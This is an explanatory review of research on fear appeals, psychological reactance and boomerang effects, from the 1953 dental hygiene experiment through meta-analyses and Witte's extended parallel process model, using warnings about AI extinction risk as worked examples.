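# Fear appeals, psychological reactance and boomerang effects in warnings of catastrophe

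## What fear appeals, reactance and boomerang effects are

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to persuade its audience to adopt a recommended belief or action. Health agencies print fear appeals on cigarette packets, road safety campaigns film them, and activists have used them against nuclear weapons, climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Psychologists have tested them in experiments since the early 1950s, mostly with threats to an individual's health. The practical question here is whether people act when someone warns the public that a technology or a war could kill everyone, or whether they deny the danger, give up, or get angry with the person who warned them.

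Institutions disagree about whether fear appeals work, even in ordinary cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) notes that, in the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. A person who says "fear backfires" may mean that a frightening message had no effect, that it had less effect than a gentle one, or that it left its audience worse off than no message would have. Each of these findings calls for different advice.

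### The parts of a warning

Take a short invented warning:

> AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone on Earth. It could happen in the next ten years, to you and your children. A treaty limiting the largest systems would prevent it. Call your representative today. It takes two minutes, and when thousands of us call, governments act.

*Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (Shen and Dillard, 2014) divides a fear appeal into a threat component and an action component. The threat is the danger as the message presents it, and it has two parts: severity, or how bad the danger is ("could kill everyone on Earth"), and susceptibility, or how likely it is to reach the listener ("in the next ten years, to you and your children"). The rest of the warning is about efficacy, the belief that people can do something about the danger. The claim that a treaty would prevent the disaster is about response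 efficacy, the belief that the remedy would work. The two-minute call is about self-efficacy, the belief that I can do my part. "Thousands of us" adds collective efficacy, the belief that we can do it together, which matters a good deal when no single person can avert the danger.

Severity and susceptibility can vary separately. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, quote two versions of a message about breast cancer. Both say that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease, but only one adds "You also run that risk!", which stresses the reader's susceptibility without describing the disease as more severe.

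Whom the danger threatens may also matter. Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, describe a 1965 experiment on attitudes to community fallout shelters. Making the message more frightening increased agreement when it described danger to the listener's family but made no difference when it described danger to the nation. Only 80 people took part, and Boster and Mongeau treat the result with caution.

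Threat is a property of the message, and fear is an emotion the message may or may not produce. Shen and Dillard cite a study of HIV/AIDS announcements in which only about two thirds of the fear appeals produced any fear, and three quarters of them changed three or more emotions. A message meant to frighten can therefore fail because it frightened nobody, in which case its failure isn't evidence about the effects of fear.

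People who become afraid can respond in two broad ways, which the psychologist Howard Leventhal named danger control and fear control. Danger control means acting against the danger, for example by picking up the phone. Fear control means managing the fear instead, perhaps by changing the channel or deciding that the warning is hype. Two other reactions are common in arguments about catastrophe. Fatalism is accepting that the danger is real but believing that nothing can stop it, so calling seems pointless. Source derogation is rejecting the message by judging its sender dishonest, biased or hostile ("they just want to sell their book").

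Reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone is taking away. Suppose the warning ended with "You have no right to stay silent. You must call today." Those sentences don't change the danger from AI, but some listeners will now feel pushed. Researchers usually measure reactance as anger plus counter-arguing. In a trial with 4,013 participants, *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, viewers first rated statements such as "The message tried to pressure me", and then rated how irritated or angry they felt and how negative their thoughts had been. Fear and reactance can occur separately, since a terrifying message need not pressure anyone and a bossy leaflet about flossing can annoy people without scaring them.

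### Working, doing nothing and making things worse

A boomerang effect is a change in the direction opposite to the one the message intended, measured against people who did not get the message. *The Boomerang Effect* (Byrne and Hart, 2009) uses a looser definition that also counts a change within one person from before the message to after it. Without a comparison group, a drop in support that has another cause can look like a boomerang. Suppose 40 percent of a town supports the AI treaty in March, a campaign then airs the warning, and support is 35 percent in May. If support in a similar town without the campaign fell to 30 percent over the same weeks, the warning increased support while something else lowered it.

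A null effect is no detectable change in either direction, though a small experiment can miss a real effect of either sign. Zhao and Fink (2020), in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, argue for treating a boomerang as a separate outcome from a failure to persuade. In their experiment with 458 people, a message that agreed with its readers' views persuaded them, while one that went against their views moved their beliefs away from the message's position.

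Many fear appeal studies compare a very frightening message with a milder one, without a control group that receives no message. If the milder message works better, that is a reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that the frightening message did harm.

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert their results to an effect size called d:

d = (average of the group that got the message − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

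The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose people rate their support for the treaty from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If the comparison group averages 50 and the group that got the warning averages 55.8, then d is 5.8 ÷ 20, or 0.29. Tannenbaum and colleagues found this same average effect when they pooled 248 samples to compare people who got a fear appeal with people who got a less frightening message or none.

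If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means about 61 percent of the people who got the message score above the comparison group's median, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. If you draw one person at random from each group, the one who got the message will have the higher score about 58 percent of the time. An effect of this size can matter across a country, though nobody would notice it in a conversation with one listener. A negative d means the group moved in the opposite direction from the one intended.

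### The dental hygiene experiment

The dispute began with an experiment on 200 Connecticut high-school students that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published in 1953. William Allen summarized it in *Attitude and Opinion Change*. Three groups each heard a different version of a recorded, illustrated 15-minute lecture on dental hygiene, with the same speaker, facts about tooth decay and advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate version described the same dangers in a factual tone, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them. A control group heard a talk about the human eye. All the students answered questionnaires a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week later.

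All three versions taught the facts equally well. Students who heard the strong version rated it more interesting and of higher quality than the other students rated theirs, but they also disliked it most. A week later, the strong version had produced no significant change in how students looked after their teeth, while the minimal version had produced the most change. The researchers then exposed the students to an argument against the lecture. Those who had heard the minimal version resisted it best. Stuteville (1970) recounts in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* that the strong group was easily persuaded that the original message was false. For people who warn about extinction, this weak resistance to counterargument is at least as worrying as the failure to change behavior, because their warnings will always be disputed.

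Janis and Feshbach concluded that a strong fear appeal becomes less effective when it raises tension without enough reassurance to relieve it. The audience then has a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) lists the three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described: inattention, aggression toward the communicator, and avoidance of the whole subject.

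By the definitions above, this experiment found no effect for the frightening lecture and a positive effect for the mild one. It found no boomerang effect, although it is known as the classic proof that fear backfires. It also measured behavior by what teenagers reported about their own habits on a questionnaire. Stuteville raises another possible explanation for the result, which is that high-school students know poor brushing rarely leads to the horrors in the frightening lecture. They may have disbelieved the lecture rather than found it too distressing, and the experiment's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

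Leventhal and his colleagues soon found the opposite. When they tried to persuade Yale seniors to get a free tetanus shot, the more frightening message worked better. Stuteville suggests that the two studies differed because a single injection ends the danger, whereas a habit has to change every day. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that it remains a guess.

### Fear as a drive, and the inverted U

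Janis and Feshbach were using what became known as the drive model. In this model, fear is like thirst. It is unpleasant and pushes a person to try things, and the person learns to repeat whatever brings relief. If a plan for brushing brings relief, that relief persuades the person to adopt the plan. If some fear remains after the advice, the person looks for relief elsewhere, and the easiest way to find it is to stop thinking about teeth.

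In its simplest form the model predicts that more fear means more persuasion. Boster and Mongeau write it as a chain of correlations, where a correlation (r) of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Let x be the frightening content of a message, y the fear people feel, and z their agreement with the advice. Then:

r(xz) = r(xy) × r(yz)

Across the published experiments, the correlation between the strength of the fear appeal and the fear people felt averaged .36. The correlation between the strength of the appeal and agreement with the message averaged .21, which corresponds to a d of about 0.43. The inferred correlation between felt fear and agreement is about .57, but this figure is rough, because estimates from single studies ranged from −.61 to 1.57 and no correlation can exceed 1.

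The simple version can't explain the dental lecture, where more fear went with less change. Janis therefore proposed in 1967 that persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls, in an inverted U. He thought that people who feel little fear brush the warning aside, while those who feel a moderate amount become vigilant and look for a sensible precaution. People who feel a great deal are too agitated to take in advice and fall back on denial.

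Two other psychologists explained the same curve differently. William McGuire argued that fear makes people both readier to yield and readier to resist. A simple calculation shows how two such effects produce a hump. Suppose fear, f, runs from 0 to 1, the push to accept the advice equals f, and the share of people still listening equals 1 − f. Persuasion is then f × (1 − f), which is 0.09 when f is 0.1, 0.25 when f is 0.5, and 0.09 again when f is 0.9. (McGuire's own curves were exponential, but the logic is the same.) Kenneth Higbee's version is the most interesting one for warnings of catastrophe. He suggested that as a message grows more frightening, the harm seems worse but also less likely, so that past some point the message becomes less persuasive because people don't believe it.

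The inverted U fits both early experiments if the dental lectures raised more fear than the peak level and the tetanus messages raised less. But Janis allowed the peak to move with the topic, the situation and the listener's personality, so a study with only two levels of fear can never contradict his theory. A fair test needs at least three levels in the same experiment. Boster and Mongeau found 14 studies of attitudes, with 2,056 participants, that they could test for a curve. The curved component averaged .09, which is within sampling error of zero. Across people, more frightening messages persuaded somewhat more, with no sign of a downturn over the amounts of fear that experimenters managed to raise.

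Shen and Dillard think studies that measure fear only once cannot test the drive model, because the model describes how fear rises and then falls within one person over a few minutes. They reanalyzed an experiment on flu vaccination in which participants reported their fear before the message, after the threat and after the recommendation. People whose fear rose and then fell ended with more favorable attitudes to the vaccine. Higher peak fear separately predicted a stronger intention to get it. This is only one data set, but it supports an idea from the 1953 model, that how frightened people are when the message ends may matter as well as how frightened they became.

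### When a prediction fails

People also use "backfire" for a loss of trust that happens much later. For example, a campaigner announces that AI will kill everyone within five years, and the audience stops listening when five years pass and it hasn't happened. This differs from a boomerang effect because reactance can occur within seconds of hearing a perfectly accurate warning. A failed prediction damages the campaigner's credibility, and can do so even if the original warning persuaded everyone who heard it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* likewise treats threatened freedom and concern about deception as separate motives for resisting a message.

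Boomerang effects and loss of trust need separate tests. To find a boomerang, a researcher randomly assigns people to hear the warning or not, and compares them afterwards. To find a loss of trust, the researcher has to follow an audience past the deadline and see whether it still believes the same speaker. Boster and Mongeau looked at three older experiments that paired frightening and mild messages with more and less credible sources, and found no strong evidence that credibility changed how well fear worked. Those experiments don't show whether a missed deadline reduces trust, because the speakers' reputations were already set and none of them had missed a predicted date.

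If someone puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, five years without one do not prove the estimate wrong, though listeners who remember only the word "extinction" may well think they do.

### Four positions

Researchers and campaigners have drawn four main conclusions about how to warn people. The first is that fear appeals generally have a modest persuasive effect and rarely do harm. The second, best known from Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, is that fear helps only when people believe that a response works and that they can carry it out, and that otherwise they try to reduce their fear rather than the danger. The third is that pressure is the problem, because people resist anyone who seems to be taking a choice away from them, however real the danger. The fourth is that human extinction is so unlike lung cancer or a car crash that findings from health campaigns may not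 apply to it.

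## The view that fear appeals work and rarely backfire

The best evidence that fear appeals work is a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues. It pooled experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, to estimate the average effect and find out what makes it larger or smaller. The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.22 to 0.35. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested several theories' predictions about when fear should backfire, and found no circumstance in which it did.

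If fear appeals work and rarely backfire, someone warning the public about a catastrophe risks little by frightening people. If they choose a weak remedy or an unreceptive audience, they would just persuade fewer people.

### How the meta-analysis worked

Tannenbaum and colleagues searched two research databases, checked the reference lists of earlier reviews and asked other researchers for unpublished work. Of 430 candidate reports, 127 qualified. To qualify, a report had to describe an experiment that measured attitudes, intentions or behavior and compared a group that got a message designed to frighten with a group that got a less frightening message, a neutral one or none.

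When an experiment had several groups, they compared the group that got the most frightening message with the one that got the least frightening alternative, preferably no message, otherwise a neutral message, and otherwise a mild fear appeal. They couldn't analyze the three kinds of comparison separately, because many articles didn't print the messages, and a message that one team called "neutral" might have been mildly frightening.

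Because the comparison groups vary, "no backfire" can mean different things. Suppose support for an AI treaty averages 50 out of 100 among people who hear nothing, 45 among people who hear a mild warning, and 48 among people who hear a terrifying one. In an experiment that included only the two warnings, the terrifying one would look like a success, even though both lowered support. This pattern would be odd, and there's no particular reason to think it is common, but an experiment can't rule it out without a no-message group.

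The effect is also small. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), a news article about the research, Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, says that fear appeals aren't a panacea and that training people in the skills they need would usually work better. She also says that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which is too generous. The meta-analysis used a standard formula to convert between d and an odds ratio, which compares the odds of acting in the two groups:

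odds ratio = e^(1.81 × d) = e^(1.81 × 0.29) ≈ 1.69

An odds ratio of 1.69 means that the frightening message less than doubles the probability that people act. If 10 percent of the comparison group would act, about 16 percent of the people who got the message would.

### What makes a fear appeal more persuasive

Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted the samples by the content of the message and by the action it recommended, then averaged each group.

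| Feature of the fear appeal | Average d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
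| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

The difference between one-time and repeated actions fits Stuteville's guess about why the frightening tetanus message succeeded and the frightening dental lecture didn't. Getting a vaccination takes less effort than exercising every week for years. By the same measure, calling a representative in response to a warning is easier than joining a movement.

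The results for severity and susceptibility matter more for warnings of extinction, which tend to stress how bad the outcome would be and to be vague about when or whether it will reach the listener. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions but may have had no effect on behavior (the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that stressed both had a clear effect on behavior (0.24 to 0.63). The two intervals overlap a good deal, so this only weakly suggests that people need to hear that the outcome could happen to them before they act.

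Audiences with more women responded more strongly. For every 10 percentage points more women in a sample, d rose by about 0.03. The average sample was 66 percent female, so extrapolating gives a d of about 0.1 for an all-male audience and about 0.4 for an all-female one. Tannenbaum and colleagues had predicted this from research suggesting that women tend to focus more than men on avoiding bad outcomes, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

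These comparisons are all between different experiments, which also differ in other ways. For example, experiments on one-time actions may more often concern vaccines. So the table doesn't show that adding an efficacy statement to a given warning would double its effect.

### Does more fear eventually backfire?

To test the inverted U, Tannenbaum and colleagues used only the 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, and compared the highest level with the middle one.

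The average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They concluded that extra fear stops helping at some point but doesn't start to hurt. That goes slightly beyond the data, because the interval also allows for extra fear to keep helping, or to do enough harm to cancel the average benefit of a fear appeal.

The individual results don't settle the question either. Ten of the 21 samples favored moderate fear, nine favored high fear and two showed no difference. One sample, 59 people in a 1965 experiment who had already received the vaccination in question, had an effect of −2.58. Without it, the simple average changes from slightly negative to slightly positive. Tannenbaum's dissertation, which used the same 248 samples, reported that fear appeals worked better when they depicted more fear. A plateau is a reasonable best guess, but I wouldn't base a campaign on it.

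*How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* compares the fear people reported after experimental messages with the fear people reported after wars, hurricanes and similar events. On a common standardized scale, the messages scored 2.15 across 80 results, and the real events scored 2.01 across 19. The similar scores weaken the common objection that laboratory messages never frighten people enough to do harm, because experimenters can't ethically terrify anyone. They don't rule it out, since someone who rates their fear as six out of seven after a video may not mean what a hurricane survivor means by a six, and the video lasts only a few minutes.

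### Warnings without a remedy

Many campaigners believe that frightening people without telling them what to do makes matters worse. Tannenbaum and colleagues split this belief into two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement backfires. The weak hypothesis is that it works less well than a fear appeal with one, and perhaps not at all.

The results contradicted the strong hypothesis, because fear appeals without an efficacy statement still had a positive average effect of 0.21, with an interval that excluded zero. They supported the weak hypothesis, because the average effect was about twice as large with an efficacy statement.

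Individual experiments give less consistent results. In a 2009 antismoking experiment by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect on intentions to quit when the message offered little efficacy (−0.01, among 277 people) and a large effect when it offered more (0.81, among 278). But in a 1987 exercise experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the fear appeal worked best with no efficacy message (1.42) and had no useful effect with a self-efficacy message alone (−0.11). Each of those groups had only 40 people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

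The most recent re-estimate, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counting only intentions and behavior, and found an average effect of 0.31. It gave the strong hypothesis a harder test by separating messages that left efficacy out from messages that actively undermined it, for instance by telling readers that a condom might not protect them from HIV. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive average effect (0.23, from 17 comparisons). Messages that called the action difficult had an average effect of 0.09, which could easily be zero. Neither kind backfired on average, though few experiments have tested them.

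This agreement with the 2015 estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Albarracín worked on both analyses, and the newer one reuses about half of the older one's samples and adds only 15 comparisons from its own search. A later meta-analysis by Ng, See and Cheung (2025), *The Influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes*, compares emotional appeals of every kind with factual ones across 22 countries, so it doesn't provide a newer estimate for fear alone.

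*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) explains why the belief in backfire persists. It found that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones, but produce both danger control (acting to reduce the threat) and fear control (reacting defensively to reduce the fear). Strong appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject or resenting the message. Some people can therefore react defensively even while the average person moves toward the recommendation. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted only attitudes, intentions and behavior, so they would have counted a message as a success if it led people to book a screening but also to dislike the health agency. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found that threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, but only six studies met their stricter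 criteria.

### What the average hides

The 248 results range from −1.57, among 52 smokers in a 1966 experiment, to 3.01, among 72 women in an unpublished dissertation on the HPV vaccine. Results from small samples vary widely by chance, but Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that about 85 percent of the variation was not due to chance. So fear appeals probably have different effects in different settings, and an average of 0.29 is compatible with some of them doing real harm. Tannenbaum and colleagues write that they identified no condition in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that none of the categories they tried had an average reliably below zero. The category that came closest, messages about death, averaged −0.11, which could have been due to chance.

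In a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, the effect of a frightening message depended heavily on which drug it described. A message about marijuana had almost no effect on non-users (−0.05) and a slightly negative effect on users (−0.17), while one about a drug that didn't exist had an effect of 1.66. Perhaps people are easier to frighten about something they have no experience of. That would be encouraging for warnings about future AI, but one imaginary drug is weak evidence.

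Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear. In those 71, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation and persuaded about as well as the messages in the other samples. This suggests the messages were generally frightening, but it doesn't show that fear was what persuaded people. The same messages may have also made people disgusted, guilty, angry or better informed.

Most of the experiments also concerned the participant's own health. Tannenbaum and colleagues classified 202 samples as health-related and 43 as not, and found nearly the same average effect in each group (0.28 and 0.31). Their 13 samples on the environment and society averaged 0.24. But Bigsby and Albarracín, who left out attitudes, found an average of only 0.06 across 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics, compared with 0.55 for cancer. It may be easier to get people to agree with a warning about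 a shared danger than to get them to act on it. The 0.06 average is a reason to doubt that health research can predict the effect of an extinction warning.

The 145 samples of university students in the 2015 analysis averaged 0.34, while the 45 samples from the general population averaged 0.14. Tannenbaum and colleagues saw no real difference because the two confidence intervals overlap, but requiring no overlap is a stricter test than necessary. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, which would normally count as a difference. However, they made ten sets of comparisons like this one, so one gap of that size could be due to chance. Still, a campaigner addressing the whole country should probably expect something closer to 0.14.

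Finally, the 0.29 estimate combines attitudes, intentions and behavior. Tannenbaum and colleagues defend this because the three moved closely together in the 17 samples that measured all of them. That is a fair reason to combine them when comparing how persuasive two messages are, but a weaker reason to expect people to act on their stated intentions.

### Frightened drivers

Road safety research distinguishes more clearly between frightening people and changing what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments from 1990 to 2011, with 3,044 people. Road safety campaigns that use threat appeals typically show the deaths and injuries that crashes cause. In the four experiments that measured fear, the correlation between seeing the threat appeal and feeling afraid was .64, equivalent to a d of about 1.7.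 The correlation between seeing the appeal and driving outcomes was .03, with an interval from −.01 to .07.

This null effect is informative because the experiments together were large enough to detect an effect of ordinary size. The top of the interval, a correlation of .07, corresponds to a d of 0.14, about half the 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found across all topics. Their 27 samples on driving averaged 0.11, which is consistent with this result.

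The two correlations don't establish that frightened drivers carried on as before, because they come mostly from different people. Only two of the 13 experiments measured both fear and a driving outcome. The experimenters asked participants about their intentions or measured their speed in a simulator or video test, never on a real road. An average near zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. In five of the studies, people whose self-esteem depended on their driving planned to take more risks after a reminder of death.

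Judging by the 2015 analysis, fear appeals are also less likely to work for driving, because careful driving is a repeated action and many of the participants were men. Carey and colleagues found no reliable effect when they looked at men separately, and young men are the drivers these campaigns most need to reach.

Evidence on behavior is scarce even for vaccines, where fear appeals should do well. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024, and concludes that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In it, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got the vaccine.

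The best counterexample to the claim that fear appeals fail is the picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet. The psychologist Gerjo Kok and his colleagues argued in 2018 that such pictures don't work. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) replied in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* that recent evidence shows they do reduce smoking. Smokers see the warning every time they reach for a cigarette and can act on it by putting the packet away, whereas people who hear a single speech about human extinction have no such repeated chance to act.

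## The view that fear needs a workable response

According to the communication researcher Kim Witte, fear helps only when people can act on the danger, as smokers can by quitting. In her extended parallel process model, published in 1992, frightened people who see no workable response try to manage their fear instead of the danger. If Witte is right, a warning that AI could kill everyone might fail because it convinced people of the danger without offering them a workable response.

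### From Leventhal to Rogers

The drive model held that fear persuades people because they adopt whatever advice relieves it. In 1970 Leventhal proposed instead that a warning starts two separate processes, danger control and fear control, which run in parallel. Someone might book a chest X-ray (danger control) while refusing to look again at the leaflet that prompted it (fear control). This explained why frightening messages could produce both action and avoidance. But Leventhal didn't specify when one process would dominate the other, so his model could fit almost any result.

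The psychologist Ronald Rogers set the feeling of fear mostly aside and concentrated on beliefs. In the first version of his protection motivation theory, from 1975, three beliefs multiply to give a person's motivation to protect themselves:

protection motivation = severity × likelihood × response efficacy

This version of the theory multiplies the beliefs together, so motivation is zero if any one of them is zero. Suppose someone rates an AI catastrophe at 1 out of 1 for severity and 0.5 for likelihood, but thinks a treaty has no chance of preventing it. Their motivation is 1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0, and making the disaster sound worse won't change that. Because the formula can't go below zero, it implies that a warning without a remedy has no effect, rather than a boomerang effect.

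Rogers added self-efficacy in 1983 and replaced the single product with two judgments. People weigh the severity and likelihood of the danger against the rewards of carrying on as before, and they weigh response efficacy and self-efficacy against the drawbacks of acting. Demirtaş-Madran (2021), in *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, treats the four beliefs about danger and efficacy as conditions a fear appeal must meet before it can change attitudes. In the pandemic, people had to believe that COVID-19 was serious, that they could catch it, that a mask would help and that they could wear one.

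Rogers's theory is better at explaining why people take precautions than why they get defensive. Witte wanted one model that explained both, so she kept Rogers's four beliefs and used them to predict which of Leventhal's two processes would dominate.

### Witte's model, step by step

The listener first judges the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, they don't go on to consider the proposed response. A person who hears that AI could kill everyone and thinks "not in my lifetime" never considers a treaty meant to prevent it, so the warning has no effect.

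If the threat seems serious and likely, the listener becomes afraid, and the fear gives them a reason to then judge efficacy, which is whether the treaty would work and whether they could do anything to bring it about. Fear can also make the danger seem larger, which produces more fear.

People's responses depend on how their judgments of threat and efficacy compare. If perceived efficacy is at least as high as perceived threat, they control the danger by looking for information, making plans and acting. Once perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy, they control their fear instead. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely. Researchers still use the model in this form. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, from 2026,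 lists avoidance, minimizing the danger and rejecting the message among the signs of fear control.

In Witte's model, threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines the kind of reaction. This gives a new reason to expect an inverted U. For a listener whose efficacy stays fixed, a more threatening message produces more action until threat exceeds efficacy, and after that it produces more defensiveness. The peak would come at a different point for each listener, which might be why it is hard to find in averages.

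Fear control can happen without a boomerang effect. Someone who never intended to call their representative, and who changes the channel when a warning about AI comes on, is no less likely to call than before. Someone who was mildly worried about AI and responds to the warning by deciding that the whole subject is hype now takes the risk less seriously. Witte's model predicts defensiveness in both people, but only the second would count toward a boomerang effect.

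### Turning the model into a score

Witte and her colleagues later built a questionnaire to tell health workers which state a person was in. It has six statements about threat and six about efficacy, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Each total therefore runs from 6 to 30. The health worker then subtracts:

score = total efficacy − total threat

A positive score predicts danger control and a negative score predicts fear control.

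Suppose a listener strongly agrees with the three statements about how severe an AI catastrophe would be (5 + 5 + 5) and agrees with the three about how likely it is to affect them (4 + 4 + 4), for a threat total of 27. They disagree with all six efficacy statements, giving each a 2, for a total of 12. Their score is 12 − 27 = −15, so the model predicts fear control. More frightening detail would lower the score further. To get it above zero without reducing the threat, a campaign would have to raise the efficacy total to 28, moving this person from "disagree" to "strongly agree" on almost every statement.

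| Listener | Threat | Efficacy | Score | Prediction from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened, sees no remedy | 27 | 12 | −15 | Fear control |
| Equally frightened, trusts the remedy | 27 | 28 | +1 | Danger control |
| Barely worried, sees no remedy | 11 | 12 | +1 | Danger control |

The listener in the last row thinks the danger is slight and the remedy is poor, so the model predicts no response, but they get the same score as someone who is frightened and ready to act. A health worker therefore has to check that the threat total is high before subtracting.

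The bigger objection is that the two totals measure different things. Subtracting one from the other assumes that one point of "this would be terrible" exactly offsets one point of "I could do something about it", and nothing in the theory justifies that assumption. The result also depends on the wording. Nearly everyone will strongly agree that human extinction would be bad, so a questionnaire whose severity statements are easy to agree with will classify more people as being in fear control than one with harder statements, even if the people are identical.

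Converting both totals to standard deviations from the average doesn't solve this. The average score in any audience would then be zero, so roughly half the audience would appear to be in fear control no matter how hopeful they were.

Adding up the efficacy statements can also give people with different beliefs the same total. A person who is certain they can make the phone call (15) and certain it is pointless (3) scores 18, as does a person who is lukewarm about both (9 + 9). Rogers's original multiplication handles this better, because an easy but useless action gives nobody a reason to act.

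Researchers can avoid the subtraction by keeping the two totals separate and testing how they combine, or by varying threat and efficacy in an experiment.

### Six experiments

*Threatening communication*, the 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, gives critics of fear appeals their best evidence. It includes only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behavior. Such an experiment has four groups, one for each combination of high or low threat and high or low efficacy. This restriction is sensible because an audience may already know how to avoid the danger. If an experiment varies only the threat, the frightening message may succeed because of that knowledge, which the experimenter never measured.

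Six studies qualified. When efficacy was high, raising the threat had a statistically significant effect on behavior (d = 0.31). Raising efficacy changed behavior by d = 0.71 when the threat was high, but had no detectable effect when the threat was low. People seem to have needed both threat and efficacy, so these studies don't support dropping the threat and just telling people what to do.

*Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012), from the same research group, reported that the effect of threat was "negative and almost significant" when efficacy was low. The confidence interval for such an estimate runs from clear harm to just above zero. The result leans toward harm, but by the usual standard it is null and does not establish that threat backfires.

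The published averages point the same way. In a single experiment with four groups, the effects have to add up:

effect of threat at low efficacy = 0.31 − 0.71 + effect of efficacy at low threat

If efficacy had no effect at low threat, the effect of threat at low efficacy would be −0.40. If efficacy had a positive effect of 0.10 at low threat, the effect of threat would be −0.30. Averages over six experiments needn't add up this neatly, so the calculation is only a rough check, but it suggests the harm, if real, wouldn't be trivial.

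Even a significant negative result wouldn't show that a frightening warning is worse than silence, because these experiments compare more threatening messages with less threatening ones.

Six studies are also very few to support a claim about how two factors interact, and a larger analysis didn't find the pattern. Bigsby and Albarracín summarize a 2007 meta-analysis by de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit, which tested whether severity and susceptibility worked better when combined with information about response efficacy. The four estimates ran from 0.09 to 0.14, and none was significant.

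*Reactions to threatening health messages* also tested whether people can foresee defensive reactions. It used two earlier experiments by Brown and colleagues, in which smokers and drinkers read booklets with either distressing pictures, such as a gangrenous foot and a surgically removed cancer of the jaw, or milder ones. Smokers who saw the distressing pictures rated their own risk lower than those who saw the milder ones. Among drinkers, the defensive reactions were significant only in those who tended toward denial and had more problems with alcohol.

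In the new study, 93 students guessed how the original readers had responded. They correctly guessed that the distressing booklets would cause more distress, but also expected them to increase people's sense of risk, by about half a standard deviation. The researchers then explained what had happened and why. A week later, about 70 of the students guessed again, this time about the other topic. Their estimates had fallen only slightly, and none of the changes was significant.

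With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, a campaigner who feels sure that a frightening video will work should test it on its intended audience, because people's intuitions about this seem to be poor. The test should measure more than whether the video frightens people, since the students were right about that part.

### The argument over cigarette packets

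In 2018 Kok, Peters and three colleagues argued that belief in fear appeals comes from ignoring theory and misreading evidence. Their article covered all kinds of threatening messages, but the debate that followed centered on graphic warnings on cigarette packets. *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, one of seven published replies, reduces their case to two claims: that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both are true, nobody should expect frightening pictures to help smokers quit.

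Defenders of fear appeals disputed this in their replies. Some pointed out that pooled experiments, like those of Tannenbaum and colleagues, showed no backfire on average, and cited evidence that pictorial warnings lead more smokers to quit.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. A message that says nothing about efficacy can still reach people who already believe they can protect themselves. People know without being told that they can avoid lung cancer by not smoking, and many students know where to get a vaccine. Evidence that such messages work doesn't show how they affect people who believe they are helpless. But the critics needed evidence about those people too, and an almost significant result from six studies wasn't enough to establish that fear harms them.

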